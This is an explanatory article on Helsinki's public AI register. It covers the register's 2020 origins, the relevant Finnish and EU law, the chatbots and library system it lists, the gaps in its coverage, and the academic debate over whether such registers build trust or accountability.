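# The Helsinki AI Register: a city's public list of its AI systems

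## What the register is and how it came about

The Helsinki AI Register is a public website on which the City of Helsinki describes the artificial intelligence systems in its services. It opened on 28 September 2020, the same day as a sister site in Amsterdam. Both are early examples of algorithm registers, public lists in which public bodies describe the algorithms or AI systems they use. The City Executive Office, Helsinki's central administration, runs the site, according to the city's *English Accessibility Notice*.

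The site's front page, the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*, gives a short overview of each system, including what it does, whom it is for, and which part of the city administration is responsible. In September 2026 it showed nine systems, one of them marked as no longer in use by the city. Each system also has its own page, called an entry, with more detail. In its introduction to the site, *Get to know AI Register*, the city invites residents to read the overviews, open the details if they are interested, and send feedback, which it counts as taking part in "building human-centred AI". Early on, the site was harder for blind residents to use because screen readers could not indicate whether a fold-out block of text was open or closed, as the city acknowledged in its accessibility notice, dated September 2020.

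The city says it publishes the register because everyone should have understandable and current information about how algorithms affect their lives. On the same page, it also claims to use urban data and AI only with residents' permission, but it does not explain there how a resident would give or refuse that permission.

### From the 2019 project to the launch

The groundwork for the register began in 2019, when six Finnish organisations started a project called Citizen Trust Through AI Transparency. The cities of Espoo and Helsinki led the project. The other participants were the Ministry of Justice, the software company Saidot, Kela (the Social Insurance Institution) and Sitra (the Finnish Innovation Fund). Sitra supported the work as part of IHAN, its programme for a fair data economy, and Suomalainen described the project for Sitra in *A Consortium of Finnish organisations seeks for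 a shared way*. Kela opened its own AI register in February 2026 (Kela).

The partners started the project because public bodies increasingly used AI and automated decisions to serve people at various points in their lives, while the people concerned had too little information about what these systems decided, who was behind them and how they worked. The partners promised an information model for public-sector AI and design guidelines for presenting the information to the public. The model is a data schema, a fixed set of fields that every description should fill in. The partners wanted it used across the public sector, partly because citizens would find the descriptions easier to read if they all had the same form. They planned to finish by the end of 2019 and to release the results under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work on stated terms.

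Helsinki and Saidot then put the idea into practice with the City of Amsterdam, which was not part of the consortium. The two cities presented their registers at the Next Generation Internet Policy Summit, a virtual conference that the European Commission and Amsterdam helped to organise, as VentureBeat reported that day. Good contemporary evidence dates the announcement to 28 September. Teivainen's *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch world's first open AI registers* gives that date, and The Next Web (2020) reproduced a tweet that Touria Meliani, deputy mayor of Amsterdam, posted the same day. Helsinki's accessibility notice, which the city approved on 25 September and recorded as created on 29 September, is consistent with this date.

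Both registers opened as public beta versions. Helsinki began with five systems: four chatbots and a program that manages the city library's collection. Amsterdam began with three, and Aik van Eemeren, its head of public technology, asked for suggestions on how to improve the site before it grew to cover all of that city's algorithms. The Next Web found the idea promising but thought both registers would need far more detail to improve public understanding.

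The two cities gave somewhat different reasons for launching their registers. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) reports that Pasi Rautio, Helsinki's project manager for data and AI, said the city expected to use more AI, could do so widely only if people trusted it, and was therefore trying to strengthen that trust "with the greatest possible openness". Meliani wanted to "create as much understanding about algorithms as possible", and added in her Twitter message that everyone has a right to know which algorithms the city uses and how they work. By Rautio's reasoning, a register succeeds if residents come to trust the city's AI, while by Meliani's it succeeds if they know more about it, even if what they learn makes them trust it less.

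Saidot, which Wray describes as a Finnish company specialising in transparent, explainable AI platforms, built both registers. It helped develop the information model in 2019 and supplied the software in 2020. Its chief executive, Meeri Haataja, also wrote a white paper on public AI registers with Rautio and Linda van de Fliert. According to Amsterdam Smart City, the three hoped it would help other governments take their first steps. Saidot sells transparency software, so it gains when more public bodies decide they need a register. That is a reason to treat its general case for registers as a supplier's case, but not to doubt its account of how the sites work. The promised open licence, however, would let a public body use the 2019 model without buying anything from Saidot. The company stayed close to the Finnish state, and *Tekoälyn hallinta* (Hotti and Mäki, 2025), a State Treasury report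 on governing AI, lists it with Microsoft and IBM among the suppliers consulted.

### The claim to be first

Meliani announced "the first algorithm register in the world", and The Next Web and Teivainen both called Amsterdam and Helsinki the first cities in the world to open such registers. Wray wrote more cautiously that the registers "are thought to be" the first of their kind, and VentureBeat said only that the two were among the first major cities to open them. None of these reports describes a search for earlier registers, and at least one, The Next Web's, was based on the cities' own press release, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

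The obvious comparison is with New York City, which created a task force on automated decision systems in 2017 to document and assess how the city used algorithms. VentureBeat reports that it was the first city in the United States to do so. After the task force published its report in 2019, members complained of a lack of transparency and said they had been unable to get information about the algorithms that city agencies used. In 2020 New York announced a new post, Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, to oversee automated decision-making.

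Helsinki and Amsterdam are the first cities known to have put a standing list of their algorithms online, with a description of each system that any resident could open, though they were not the first to set out to document their algorithms. New York's experience suggests why this was harder than it sounds. A city has to get the information from its own departments before it can publish anything, and the members of New York's official task force had failed to do that.

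### A voluntary list, and the principles that came later

When the register launched, no rule required Helsinki's departments to list their systems. Haataja told The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities* that agencies were doing it "voluntarily for building and retaining trust with their citizens", and the newsletter concluded that the registers would not be comprehensive. By contrast, the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* describes the site as a constantly updated view of all the AI systems the city currently uses. These accounts could both be true if every department volunteered, but readers cannot check this from the register because it does not show unregistered systems.

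The criteria for inclusion were also loose. Amsterdam defined AI as software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning to make predictions or decisions, or to give advice. Helsinki also included simpler programs that the public might regard as AI but experts might not, a spokesperson told The Batch. This allows the list to include rule-based chatbots, which recognise the topic of a question and return an answer or dialogue that staff wrote in advance.

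Helsinki adopted general principles for data and AI in 2023, three years after it opened the register. The eight principles cover privacy, safety, transparency, explainability, accountability and trust, fair treatment without discrimination, a human-centred approach, and human oversight (how people monitor, correct or overrule a system in use). The data scientist Mikko Niemi told Wray that city staff and other stakeholders worked on the principles for about 16 months (*Helsinki commits to explainable AI and human oversight*, 2023).

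Several of the pledges concern what the city tells the public. Helsinki undertakes to share all relevant information unless the law forbids it, to disclose known shortcomings in its data and, when possible, to publish source code. It will name a responsible party for every service that uses AI, who also acts as a contact for residents. Where a system carries notable risks or legal effects, the city must be able to explain an individual result or the general logic of the algorithm. Niemi did not think the city had yet met a case complicated and risky enough to need special measures for this, which suggests that its AI was modest in 2023. By then the city had written a contract clause for AI purchases but had not finished working out how to monitor and uphold the principles.

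The national government had a larger plan, the AuroraAI programme, which tried to join up public services around citizens' needs with the help of AI-based data analysis. Dan, Kalliokoski and Shahzad (2024) reviewed the programme in *Trust in Public Sector AI*. They expected such services to cost less, work better and please users more, but also to bring risks and ethical dilemmas that need further study. According to Mayors of Europe's *Helsinki*, the programme was on hold from 2023 because its governance was too complex and many public institutions were not ready for it. AuroraAI's values inspired Hester, Helsinki's health and social services chatbot, according to the same article, but this is a secondary account, and the city's own overview of Hester does not mention the programme.

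### What Finnish law obliges authorities to publish

Finland has a strong tradition of open government. Its law does not require a list like Helsinki's, though it does require several related things.

The first section of the *Act on the Openness of Government Activities* (1999, English text on WIPO Lex) makes official documents public unless a law provides otherwise. This helps people who want to see a document about an AI system, but residents who have never heard of the system will hardly know what to ask for. The principle does not by itself oblige an authority to publish a plain description of the system online.

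The *Act on Information Management in Public Administration* (2019), as translated by Finland's Ministry of Finance, goes further. It has applied since January 2020 and covers municipalities. Section 5 requires each authority to maintain an internal model of its information management, listing the name and purpose of every information system and the body responsible for it. The section does not require the authority to publish this inventory. Section 28 requires the authority to publish a separate description of its stores of information and its case register. This description must state which systems hold the information, what groups of data they contain, what search terms work, and whom to ask for access. Its purpose is to help people find documents, and an authority can comply in full without revealing that any of its systems uses AI.

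Finland has had specific rules for automated decisions since 1 May 2023, when three amending acts took effect. The Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who check that authorities follow the law, had found that the automated procedures of the Tax Administration and Kela lacked the necessary legal basis. A committee of the Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament, cited these findings before parliament passed the acts.

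The amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023, Finlex), sets out when an authority may issue a decision that no human has checked and approved. Either the case must require no individual discretion, or an official must already have exercised it. The decision must also follow "processing rules" that a person has written in advance to steer the software, which appears to rule out a model that has learned its own rules from data. An individual must generally be able to demand a free review, unless the decision grants what the person asked for and affects no other party. Software may not decide that review. The authority must also tell the recipient that it decided the case automatically and where to find its "deployment decision".

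A deployment decision is the closest thing in Finnish law to an entry in Helsinki's register. The amendment to the information management act, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), also in Finlex, requires an authority to make one before it starts to decide cases automatically. The document must give the legal grounds, the documents the decision is based on, the planned starting date, the decision-maker and a contact for questions. The authority must publish it on its website, together with information about its use of automated decisions and anything else central to its clients' rights. For example, the KEHA Centre, a state agency for employment administration, announced in *Automated decision-making* (2024) that software would issue employment statements at the start and end of a person's job search. Authorities had 18 months to comply with the amendment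 for procedures already in use.

These duties cover cases that matter more to people than most of what Helsinki lists. An employment statement, for example, can affect someone's unemployment benefit. But each authority publishes its decisions on its own site, and only for procedures that settle a case without human approval. The duties therefore don't cover a chatbot that answers questions about parking or a program that moves library books between branches.

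Chatbots fall under the third amendment, *Laki digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), also in Finlex. An authority may use a chatbot to give advice if it has verified the content beforehand, tells users that they are exchanging messages with an automated service, and offers them a way to reach a human and save the conversation. The authority must also name a person who monitors the quality of the advice. Users learn about the chatbot when they use it, and the act does not require authorities to list chatbots anywhere.

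In the *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), a bill to change the same law, the Finnish Government concedes that the current demand for verified content excludes many AI-based chatbots, because nobody can check all their answers in advance. The bill would let authorities use these chatbots if they verify before deployment that the advice is lawful, supervise it in use and keep human advice available. The government wants the change to take effect on 1 January 2027 or soon after. Its summary of the proposal includes no public register.

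The EU AI Act of 2024 requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk AI systems, those in the categories with the strictest duties short of a ban. Examples are systems that select students or help decide who receives public benefits. The Finnish government notes in its bill that the act places no requirements on most AI systems, and that a system that only gives advice will normally fall outside the high-risk group, although software that gives health advice may be an exception if it counts as a medical device. Finland's Act 1377/2025, in force since January 2026, covers supervising authorities and penalties.

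None of these laws requires Helsinki to keep a general public list of its AI systems. The city could stop updating the register without breaking any of them, as long as it met its separate duties on documents, automated decisions, chatbots and high-risk systems.

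## What the register records and which systems it lists

No law prescribes what the register must contain, so the city and its partners decided. A 2020 white paper by Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio describes their design. They wanted a standard record that people could search and archive, and that would follow a system from its development until the authority dismantled it. The authority would write each entry with help from its suppliers and cover eight aspects of the system. Most of the eight are recognisable in Helsinki's entries.

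| Aspect in the white paper | Where Helsinki's entries cover it |
|---|---|
| Purpose and impacts | Overview at the top, mainly purpose and expected benefits |
| Accountability | Contact details: department, contact person or team, supplier |
| Datasets | "Datasets" |
| Data processing | "Data processing" |
| Non-discrimination | "Non-discrimination" |
| Human oversight | "Human oversight" |
| Risks and their mitigation | "Risk management" |
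| Explainability | No heading of its own; partly under "Data processing" |

An entry opens with the overview and contact details, followed by five headings that readers can click to see more. The overviews devote much more space to the benefits the city hopes for than to other effects a system might have. Explainability gets the least space, although the city had promised in *Ethical principles and the algorithm register*, a chapter of its data strategy, that the register would help customers "understand the decision logic behind services". This gap matters little for a rule-based chatbot, which makes hardly any decisions that need explaining, but it would matter a good deal for a system that ranked applicants for a service.

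### The parking chatbot, field by field

The City of Helsinki's *Parking chatbot* is a good example of a full entry. The overview describes a service on the city's parking website that answers questions automatically. The city hopes it will help people find the right information faster than browsing the website, and uses it to try out new technology. The contact details list the department in charge (the Urban Environment Division), a named member of staff, an email address and a phone number. The supplier is IBM.

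The chatbot runs on Watson Assistant, IBM's software for building chatbots, in a data centre in Frankfurt. A resident types a question in their own words, and a machine-learning model identifies its topic. The chatbot then follows a dialogue that staff have prepared for that topic. It can also look up addresses, parking meters, payment zones and resident parking areas in the city's map service, and it uses the resident's location if they consent. If the chatbot cannot answer, the resident can contact a customer service adviser.

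The model learned from sample questions that the city's service experts supplied. In IBM's customer story *Tearing down silos to build better delivery of city services* (May 2023), Janne Kantsila, a city automation specialist, explains that the developers of another chatbot took this approach because they had no logs of customer service chats, so they held short workshops with staff instead. According to the parking entry, some of the sample questions are also used to test the model, but it is not clear whether the developers kept these out of the training. Even if they did, questions that staff recall are probably tidier than what residents type, and the chatbot cannot correct spelling mistakes.

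The chatbot logs every question and answer, and its developers read the logs to find topics where the answers fall short. The logs are deleted after six months, but statistics on use are kept. The chatbot also collects the topics it could not handle, and experts write new dialogues for them. Human oversight consists mostly of reviewing the logs afterwards. Staff approve the wording of answers in advance, but nobody checks an individual answer before the resident acts on it.

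Under "Non-discrimination", the City of Helsinki writes that the chatbot works in Finnish, Swedish and English, and that its trouble with spelling may hinder non-native speakers. This admission is useful, but the entry includes no test of how much worse the chatbot works for them.

The section on risks is the most concrete. Residents might type personal data that the chatbot didn't ask for, so the system automatically deletes social security numbers and email addresses from the logs, and staff remove what it misses. IBM handles the risk of attacks that could take the service offline. The chatbot might also give wrong advice that could lead to a parking fine. Staff monitor the dialogues and data sources to prevent this, and a driver who is fined anyway can file a claim online, by post, by email or in person.

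Residents are most likely to need this part of the entry, because it connects a specific harm to a remedy. But the driver would presumably have to show what the chatbot had answered, and the city does not explain whether its logs could be used for this. The 2023 law on chatbots helps because it requires the authority to let users save the conversation.

### What the entry leaves out

The city writes that it regularly records quality measures for the parking chatbot, including the share of questions it answers correctly. The entry does not give the results or explain who decides whether an answer is correct.

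Other kinds of figures that would fit easily into a register entry have been published elsewhere. IBM, the supplier, reported in 2023 that the city's chatbots together handled up to 300 customer contacts a day and could deal with most inquiries from start to finish, but it gave no percentage for the second claim. The City of Helsinki's *Sotebotti Hester serves Helsinki residents 24/7* reports that the city's health and social services chatbot alone receives thousands of inquiries a month.

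The parking entry has no dates either. Readers cannot tell when the city introduced the chatbot, when someone last revised the text, or whether a stated shortcoming still exists. The omission matters because the register was supposed to document a system throughout its life, and readers cannot learn from an undated description what the city knew about a system when something went wrong.

IBM's account of the training data also differs from the register's. According to IBM, Helsinki released chatbot training data through Helsinki Region Infoshare, an open data service, so that other Finnish cities would not have to start from scratch. The parking entry describes the training material as city property that the city "has not licensed", and does not link to any published version. The two accounts may concern different chatbots, but someone who relied on the entry would not learn that the city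 had released any chatbot training data.

### Frank admissions and copied text

Obotti, which recommends books at Helsinki's central library, Oodi, has a different supplier, the Finnish company HeadAI. Obotti compares a reader's interests with book descriptions from Finna, an open catalogue of Finnish museums, libraries and archives, then checks the library's own system to see which books are available. In *Oodi's book recommendation service Obotti*, the City of Helsinki rates the risk as low but admits that someone could teach the service to give offensive recommendations. Library experts steer each of Obotti's six themed chatbots with keywords, and an expert could choose keywords that lead to bad recommendations.

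Obotti accepts only keywords that it can link to its existing language model. The city says the most important safeguard is that only designated experts teach it, but this does little to protect against a misguided expert. Still, few residents would have thought of this weakness themselves, and the city gained nothing obvious by publishing it.

The technical part of the same entry is much less helpful. It describes HeadAI's product as "cognitive artificial intelligence" with five components, one of them a "cognitive core", and says the language model is based on more than ten years of scientific research. This reads like the supplier's sales material. A resident can work out fairly well how the parking chatbot arrives at an answer, but not why Obotti recommends one available book over another.

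Three more City of Helsinki entries describe chatbots built on IBM's software: *Outdoors chatbot Urho*, *The rental apartment search chatbot* and *International House Helsinki Chatbot Into*, which advises people moving to the region from abroad. The entries share a data schema, so the differences between the systems are easy to see. All three delete conversation logs after 30 days, compared with six months for parking, and the city gives no reason for the difference. Urho and the rental chatbot work only in Finnish, and Into works only in English.

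The entries also share much of their wording. Staff who monitor the parking chatbot, Urho and Into are all asked to improve the "retrievability of recommendations", a phrase that would suit Obotti better than a program that explains parking zones. The copying seems to have weakened the "Risk management" sections, though it is harmless where the systems are alike. For Urho, the rental chatbot and Into, the city discusses only the risk that users enter personal data. It does not mention wrong advice, although a newcomer who misunderstands an official service could lose more than the price of a parking fine. A common schema gets every department to fill in the risk field, but it does not ensure that anyone thinks about the risks of the particular system.

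The library's material management system is the only listed system that is not a chatbot. The library has about 1.8 million items, and most of them now "float", meaning a book can stay at the library where a customer returned it instead of being sent back to a home branch. Small radio tags show where each item is. Staff set rules for how full the shelves should be, and the system helps them spread new material evenly and move the surplus, some of it to a closed store at the Pasila library. The Danish company Lyngsoe Systems built the system, which handles no personal data.

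The City of Helsinki's front-page overview of this system mentions rules and parameters but no model that learns from data, so the system seems to be one of the simpler programs that meet the register's loose criteria. In September 2026, the description still placed the system in its "deployment phase", more than seven years after the library introduced it in May 2019.

### From five systems to nine

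The register grew slowly. A catalogue page dated 2021, *City of Helsinki AI Register*, lists the same five systems as the register did at its launch: the parking chatbot, the library system, a maternity clinic chatbot called NeRo, another chatbot for health centres, and Obotti. Wray counted eight listings in December 2023. In September 2026, the front page listed nine systems: the library system and eight chatbots, including the discontinued Urho.

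Six of the nine systems were new since 2021: Urho, Into, the rental chatbot, Talbotti (which answers questions about invoices), a chatbot about summer job vouchers for young people, and Hester, the health and social services chatbot. NeRo and the health centre chatbot were no longer on the front page, and Hester now covers their subjects.

The health centre chatbot began as a Finnish-language pilot that directed people with non-urgent questions to the right place for treatment, according to the City of Helsinki's *Healthcare chatbot 24/7*. NeRo, the chatbot for maternity and child health clinics, went offline for a time and returned in March, apparently of 2022, on IBM's software. The city's *Popular NeRo chat of maternity and child health clinics is back* announced the return and plans for more chatbots in health and social services. According to IBM, the old NeRo had a different structure,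 so the developers had to redesign how it sorted questions and rewrite much of the dialogue.

The city then decided to combine these services. By May 2023, six health and social services shared what Kantsila called a "multi-chatbot". He wanted to make the divisions within the city organisation invisible to users. Hester works this way, drawing on several collections of answers. The same answer can be used in many conversations, so a maternity clinic and a health station do not each maintain their own reply to the same question. Hester now covers subjects including oral health, pregnancy, mental health, housing and money problems, and users can switch to a live chat with staff.

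Hester is probably the most sensitive system on the list, since people may ask it about an illness or about being unable to pay their rent. Residents can learn from the front page what Hester covers, but not that it replaced two systems that the register once described separately.

Urho's retirement is slightly easier to see. Its entry carried no retirement notice in August 2025. By September 2026 the front page had notices at the top and bottom of the overview, but the text between them still described the chatbot as in use on the sports and recreation pages. The city gave no closing date or reason, which falls well short of the white paper's expectation that registers would document how an authority dismantles a system.

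### A possible move to the city's main website

The register may have grown since September, when it listed nine systems. In October 2026, the search box on Helsinki's main website, hel.fi, carried a notice that the search uses AI. The notice appears, for example, on the city's budget page, the City of Helsinki's *Talousarvio* (2023), which the city updated that month. It links to an explanation of the search in a section of hel.fi whose address contains the Finnish word for "AI register". The search was not among the nine systems listed in September.

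The city has apparently started to publish register entries on its main website. It may be moving the whole register there or running both sites side by side. The link also puts the information where people use the system, so it can reach people who have never heard of the register, which the original site could not do.

It is unclear whether the register still runs on Saidot's software. The front page, the introduction and the entries discussed above do not name Saidot as the site's supplier. The City of Helsinki's accessibility notice does not either, but it dates from the launch, when Saidot certainly was the supplier, so the missing name is not evidence that the city has since changed software. A section within hel.fi would more naturally run on the city's own publishing system, but the city has not confirmed that the register does.

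### Does the list cover all of the city's AI?

The city has given different answers about whether the register is complete. It has said the register shows all the AI systems it currently uses. In 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi understood complete coverage to be a future plan in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. Rautio was more doubtful in *How does your city use and manage your digital data?*, a 2023 article by the European city network Eurocities about its new common data schema for registers. He said Helsinki had almost 40,000 employees and many projects, and "we don't know if we have registered entirely all our algorithms". He added that how to define AI and what belonged in the register were also open questions.

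Rautio's answer deserves more weight than the promotional text, since he had worked on the register from the start and was admitting a weakness in it. To address that weakness, the city set up specialist teams for AI and data. City staff who start a project that might involve AI are now more likely to work with these teams, which know that AI systems should go in the register. This should help with new projects, but would probably do less to catch AI features that a supplier adds to software the city already has.

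On the register's introductory page, the City of Helsinki describes AI as systems that observe their environment and process information without continuous guidance, and gives examples such as identifying people or controlling traffic. This definition is broad enough to cover a great deal of software, so it does little to settle which systems belong on the register.

Other documents describe AI in use that is missing from the September 2026 list. The City of Helsinki (2026) writes in its principles for communications, dated 2 March 2026, that it uses AI to draft, summarise and structure texts. A person always checks what the city publishes and takes responsibility for it, and the city promises to tell readers when AI generated the content. The principles do not name the tools. None of the nine overviews describes a system for this work or any other system that composes new text.

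IBM also describes an internal assistant that helps city employees with IT problems and searches a large collection of instructions when it has no ready answer. This assistant was not on the register in December 2023. The register had eight listings then, and at least one of them, the library system, was not an assistant. IBM had counted ten virtual assistants in operation that May. It may have counted differently, or the city may have merged or closed some assistants in between.

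If the city has a rule that leaves out internal tools, it has not applied it consistently, because the library system is largely a tool for staff and has been on the list since the first day. Readers also could not infer such a rule from the claim to list "all" systems. These omissions could still be defended on the grounds that the register is for services that residents use. The front page refers to AI "as part of our city services", and the city promised in its data strategy to register the algorithms in its digital services.

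It is harder to say whether the register should list trials, because a city might reasonably wait to see whether it will keep a system. *Helsinki accelerates AI and automation in city services* (Wray, 2021) describes ten short experiments with AI and software automation, including shift planning, monitoring traffic emissions and checking student data across registers. From January to October 2024, 1,000 employees tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in programs such as Word and Teams. The city excluded teams that process personal data or deal directly with residents, because it had not yet resolved the legal questions.

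In a later experiment, the city and the software company Digia tested an assistant that finds information for staff who assess what care elderly people need. This work is closer to decisions about individuals than parking advice is, and the stakes are much higher. Participants reported that their weekly search time fell from about four hours to two, according to AllMind AI's *AI speeds up service needs assessment in Helsinki by over 50%*. The figure is weak evidence of the benefit because it comes from a news aggregator's summary of self-reports. The September list does not include the assistant.

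The absence of planned systems from the register is not a failing. The City of Helsinki's *Tekoälypalvelun hankinta* (2023) invited bids in March 2023 for an AI service to process more of the city's purchase invoices automatically, but this does not show that the city went on to use one. In April 2026 the Urban Environment Division invited suppliers to discuss cameras that read number plates, and the City of Helsinki's *Kutsu markkinavuoropuheluun* (2026) stressed that this was not yet a call for bids. Wray reported that, from the start, Amsterdam's register included a program to monitor parking compliance. If Helsinki buys the cameras, whether it lists them will be a fair test of the criticism that such registers include only harmless systems.

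## What scholars and interview studies say about its value

In their commentary *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued that such registers include only harmless systems. They were replying to Floridi, who had praised the Helsinki and Amsterdam registers within a month of their launch. They disagreed with him about what a public list of AI systems can achieve. Later studies help to judge between the two views, although most of the evidence comes from the Netherlands.

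### Floridi's case for the registers

Floridi liked how dull the listed systems were. He called them "ordinary digital technology" for matters such as parking and maintenance reports, and hoped the registers would make people more aware of the AI they already use and less preoccupied with superintelligence. He compared AI to a utility such as gas or water, but one that can also solve problems that would otherwise take human intelligence. He thought cities could govern it through the well-tested rules they already have for running public services, and found this refreshing after so many separate codes of AI ethics.

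He also expected the idea to spread easily. A city can start with a few entries and add more later, and cities that keep registers can learn from one another which systems work, for what and for whom.

Saidot argued that openness builds trust. Floridi thought this sensible but possibly insufficient, because trust also requires accountability. He wanted feedback to have "real teeth" and wanted residents to help design a service before the city introduces it. Through the registers, the cities invited comments only on what they had already made available.

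His boldest claim was that it does not matter whether anyone checks the registers, because the possibility that someone is watching is enough to improve decisions about how to use AI. If he is right, a register with hardly any readers could still be worth keeping. But officials have little reason to fear scrutiny if they can leave a system off the list, or if outsiders could not spot a problem from its entry. Helsinki's departments joined the register voluntarily, so a department that expected criticism could presumably have stayed out.

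### Cath and Jansen's reply

Cath and Jansen, drawing on their doctoral research and fieldwork in the Netherlands, called the registers a laudable first step. But they objected that both cities listed systems on an opt-in basis and left out welfare and law enforcement, where algorithms have often been implicated in discrimination. Their main example was an automated system that the Dutch government used to detect welfare fraud. The government revealed little about how it worked, and activists and lawyers successfully challenged it in court. Cath and Jansen doubted that such a secretive government would have put the system on a voluntary register.

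They also objected that Amsterdam's register covered only the city's own systems. It included the city's automated parking checks but not the commercial scanning vehicles on the same streets, and an experiment in monitoring crowds but not police trials of facial recognition in the same places. A partial list could therefore leave residents with a worse understanding of who was watching them.

Cath and Jansen's broadest objection was that the registers make AI seem normal before anyone has asked whether a city needs it. The city describes a system only after introducing it, so public discussion starts too late. They warned of "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that make people feel safe without protecting them.

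Cath and Jansen also rejected Floridi's claim about watching. They argued that research suggests watching the powerful often fails to hold them to account, and that the work usually falls to a few overburdened experts, campaigners and journalists. They said they were already scrutinising Dutch algorithms themselves, and they doubted that the registers would tell them enough. They added that Amsterdam's own staff knew about these limits.

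### Which objections apply to Helsinki

The complaint about harmless systems fits Helsinki better than Amsterdam. Cath and Jansen themselves report that one of Amsterdam's three entries described a program that estimated how likely people were to be renting out their homes illegally to tourists. That enforcement tool fits poorly with their description of the listed uses as "largely uncontentious". Helsinki listed only chatbots and a library system when they wrote, and still did in September 2026.

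This does not show that Helsinki kept its sensitive systems off the list. The state agency Kela handles national social security benefits, and the police are a national force, so even a complete city register would omit much of welfare and policing. The systems known to be missing from Helsinki's list are mostly software for staff. The most sensitive is the assistant that the city tried out for assessing elderly people's care needs, though that was an experiment.

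The objection that the city's list leaves out other bodies' systems applies more easily. A resident who wants to know how AI affects their benefits has to look at Kela's register, which opened more than five years after Helsinki's. Someone who knows only the city's list could easily underestimate how much AI the public sector uses.

Cath and Jansen also noticed that Amsterdam had removed two entries from its register during 2021 without a clear explanation. One, about a system for monitoring social distancing, was still on the website but no longer on the homepage. Helsinki's front page also has no mention of the two early health chatbots that Hester replaced.

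It is harder to judge whether Helsinki's register makes AI seem normal too soon. The city said it wanted to win trust so that it could use more AI, which fits Cath and Jansen's suspicion that it does. None of the eight aspects in the register's original design specifically concerns whether the city could have managed without AI. However, Cath and Jansen describe no Finnish harm comparable to the Dutch welfare cases, and a parking chatbot needs much less debate beforehand than a fraud detector.

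### What residents wanted to know

The best evidence from the Helsinki area concerns what people wanted before the register existed. In *Trustworthy AI Services in the Public Sector*, Drobotowicz, Kauppinen and Kujala (2021) asked what citizens require of public AI services to trust them. Drobotowicz also presented the work in a conference poster, *Design of trustworthy and inclusive AI services in the public sector* (2021).

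The 24 participants all lived in Greater Helsinki and varied in age, education, nationality and knowledge of AI. The researchers held 21 interviews and a design workshop with eight people, some of whom must also have been interviewed. The participants discussed invented AI services, which the researchers based on conversations with Finnish public-sector representatives to keep them realistic.

All the participants wanted public AI services to be transparent. They asked what a service was for, what data it used and where the data came from, and wanted explanations that were easy to understand. They also wanted control over their personal data and human involvement in the service. The researchers turned the requests for transparency into 27 questions on five topics.

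According to the poster, the results influenced the creation of Helsinki's register. Drobotowicz was describing the impact of her own work, but the claim is plausible. The poster lists Saidot, Kela and Sitra as collaborators, all partners in the 2019 consortium project.

Helsinki's entry for the parking chatbot answers most of these questions, including those about purpose, data sources and human involvement. Residents have less control over their personal data. They can refuse to share their location, for example, but the city decides how long to keep the conversation logs.

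Drobotowicz's master's thesis, *Guidelines for Designing Trustworthy AI Services in the Public Sector*, adds that people need to know when AI is used and why they receive a specific result. A register describes a system in general, so it cannot explain one person's result. People who use a chatbot on another website also will not learn from the register that they are talking to software unless they check it.

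More than 30 people took part in the thesis research, which included user testing. Positive views of public-sector AI outnumbered negative ones. Older people with little education and younger AI specialists held the most negative views. It would be hard to write a single register entry that satisfies both groups, since the specialists would probably want technical detail that the older group could not use.

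These studies are a reasonable guide to what a register entry should contain, but much weaker evidence that residents will read one. People can sincerely tell an interviewer they want information and then never look for it.

### Does filling in a register change how officials behave?

In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) looked for effects that do not depend on many people reading the registers. She interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, some from public organisations that make registers and others from the oversight authorities and watchdogs expected to use them. She also analysed 33 policy documents. Her sample did not include Helsinki.

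*AI Registers for Public Organizations*, her earlier slides with a colleague (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), lists the first 20 interviews as six with responsible managers, seven with oversight authorities and seven with watchdogs. A research plan from the same year, *Het Algoritmeregister voor Publieke Organisaties*, gives the data protection authority, the ombudsman, Amnesty and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom as examples of the outsiders she intended to approach. Such people should be better able than most residents to act on a register entry.

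They did not find the registers useful at the time. Nieuwenhuizen also found that public organisations disclosed information selectively, which supports Cath and Jansen. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, report from her study that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

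The interviews in the 2023 slides suggest why the results were so limited. One interviewee said the original aim had been to let citizens check that there was no unlawful discrimination, but that the aim had since become so vague that it was hard to tell what information would serve it. Another said that organisations wanted a register but did not provide the means to maintain it, so it became "a kind of token gesture". A policy officer said that a debate with citizens sounded good in a guideline, but that the organisation was still working out how to hold one.

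Nieuwenhuizen nevertheless saw a potential "disciplining effect". As Peljto and colleagues explain it, registration makes civil servants consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. In Floridi's mechanism, officials behave better because someone may be watching, whereas this effect can come from filling in the register, even if nobody outside the organisation reads it. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that the registers were not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations.

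The evidence for this effect is suggestive at best. The interviewee whom Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet quote to illustrate it predicted that the effect "would also apply to algorithms" rather than describing something that had happened. The abstract of the final article also calls the effect potential. Interviews can show that officials believe a register makes them more careful, but a firmer test would compare what they did before and after they started filling it in.

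The effect probably also depends on how an organisation treats the register. In the 2023 research, some Dutch organisations saw it as a way to govern their algorithms, while others saw it as just an endpoint. Organisations that use it for governance have to take stock of their algorithms, classify their risks and document them internally before publishing anything. Those that fill in a form at the end may have little opportunity to change the system.

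Helsinki's entries give mixed evidence on whether registration encourages staff to think about their systems. The Obotti entry frankly admits the chatbot's weakness, which is the kind of thinking registration is supposed to encourage. The risk sections for three other chatbots are nearly identical and look more like form-filling. The entries don't show what staff would have considered without the register.

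### What outsiders can do with an entry

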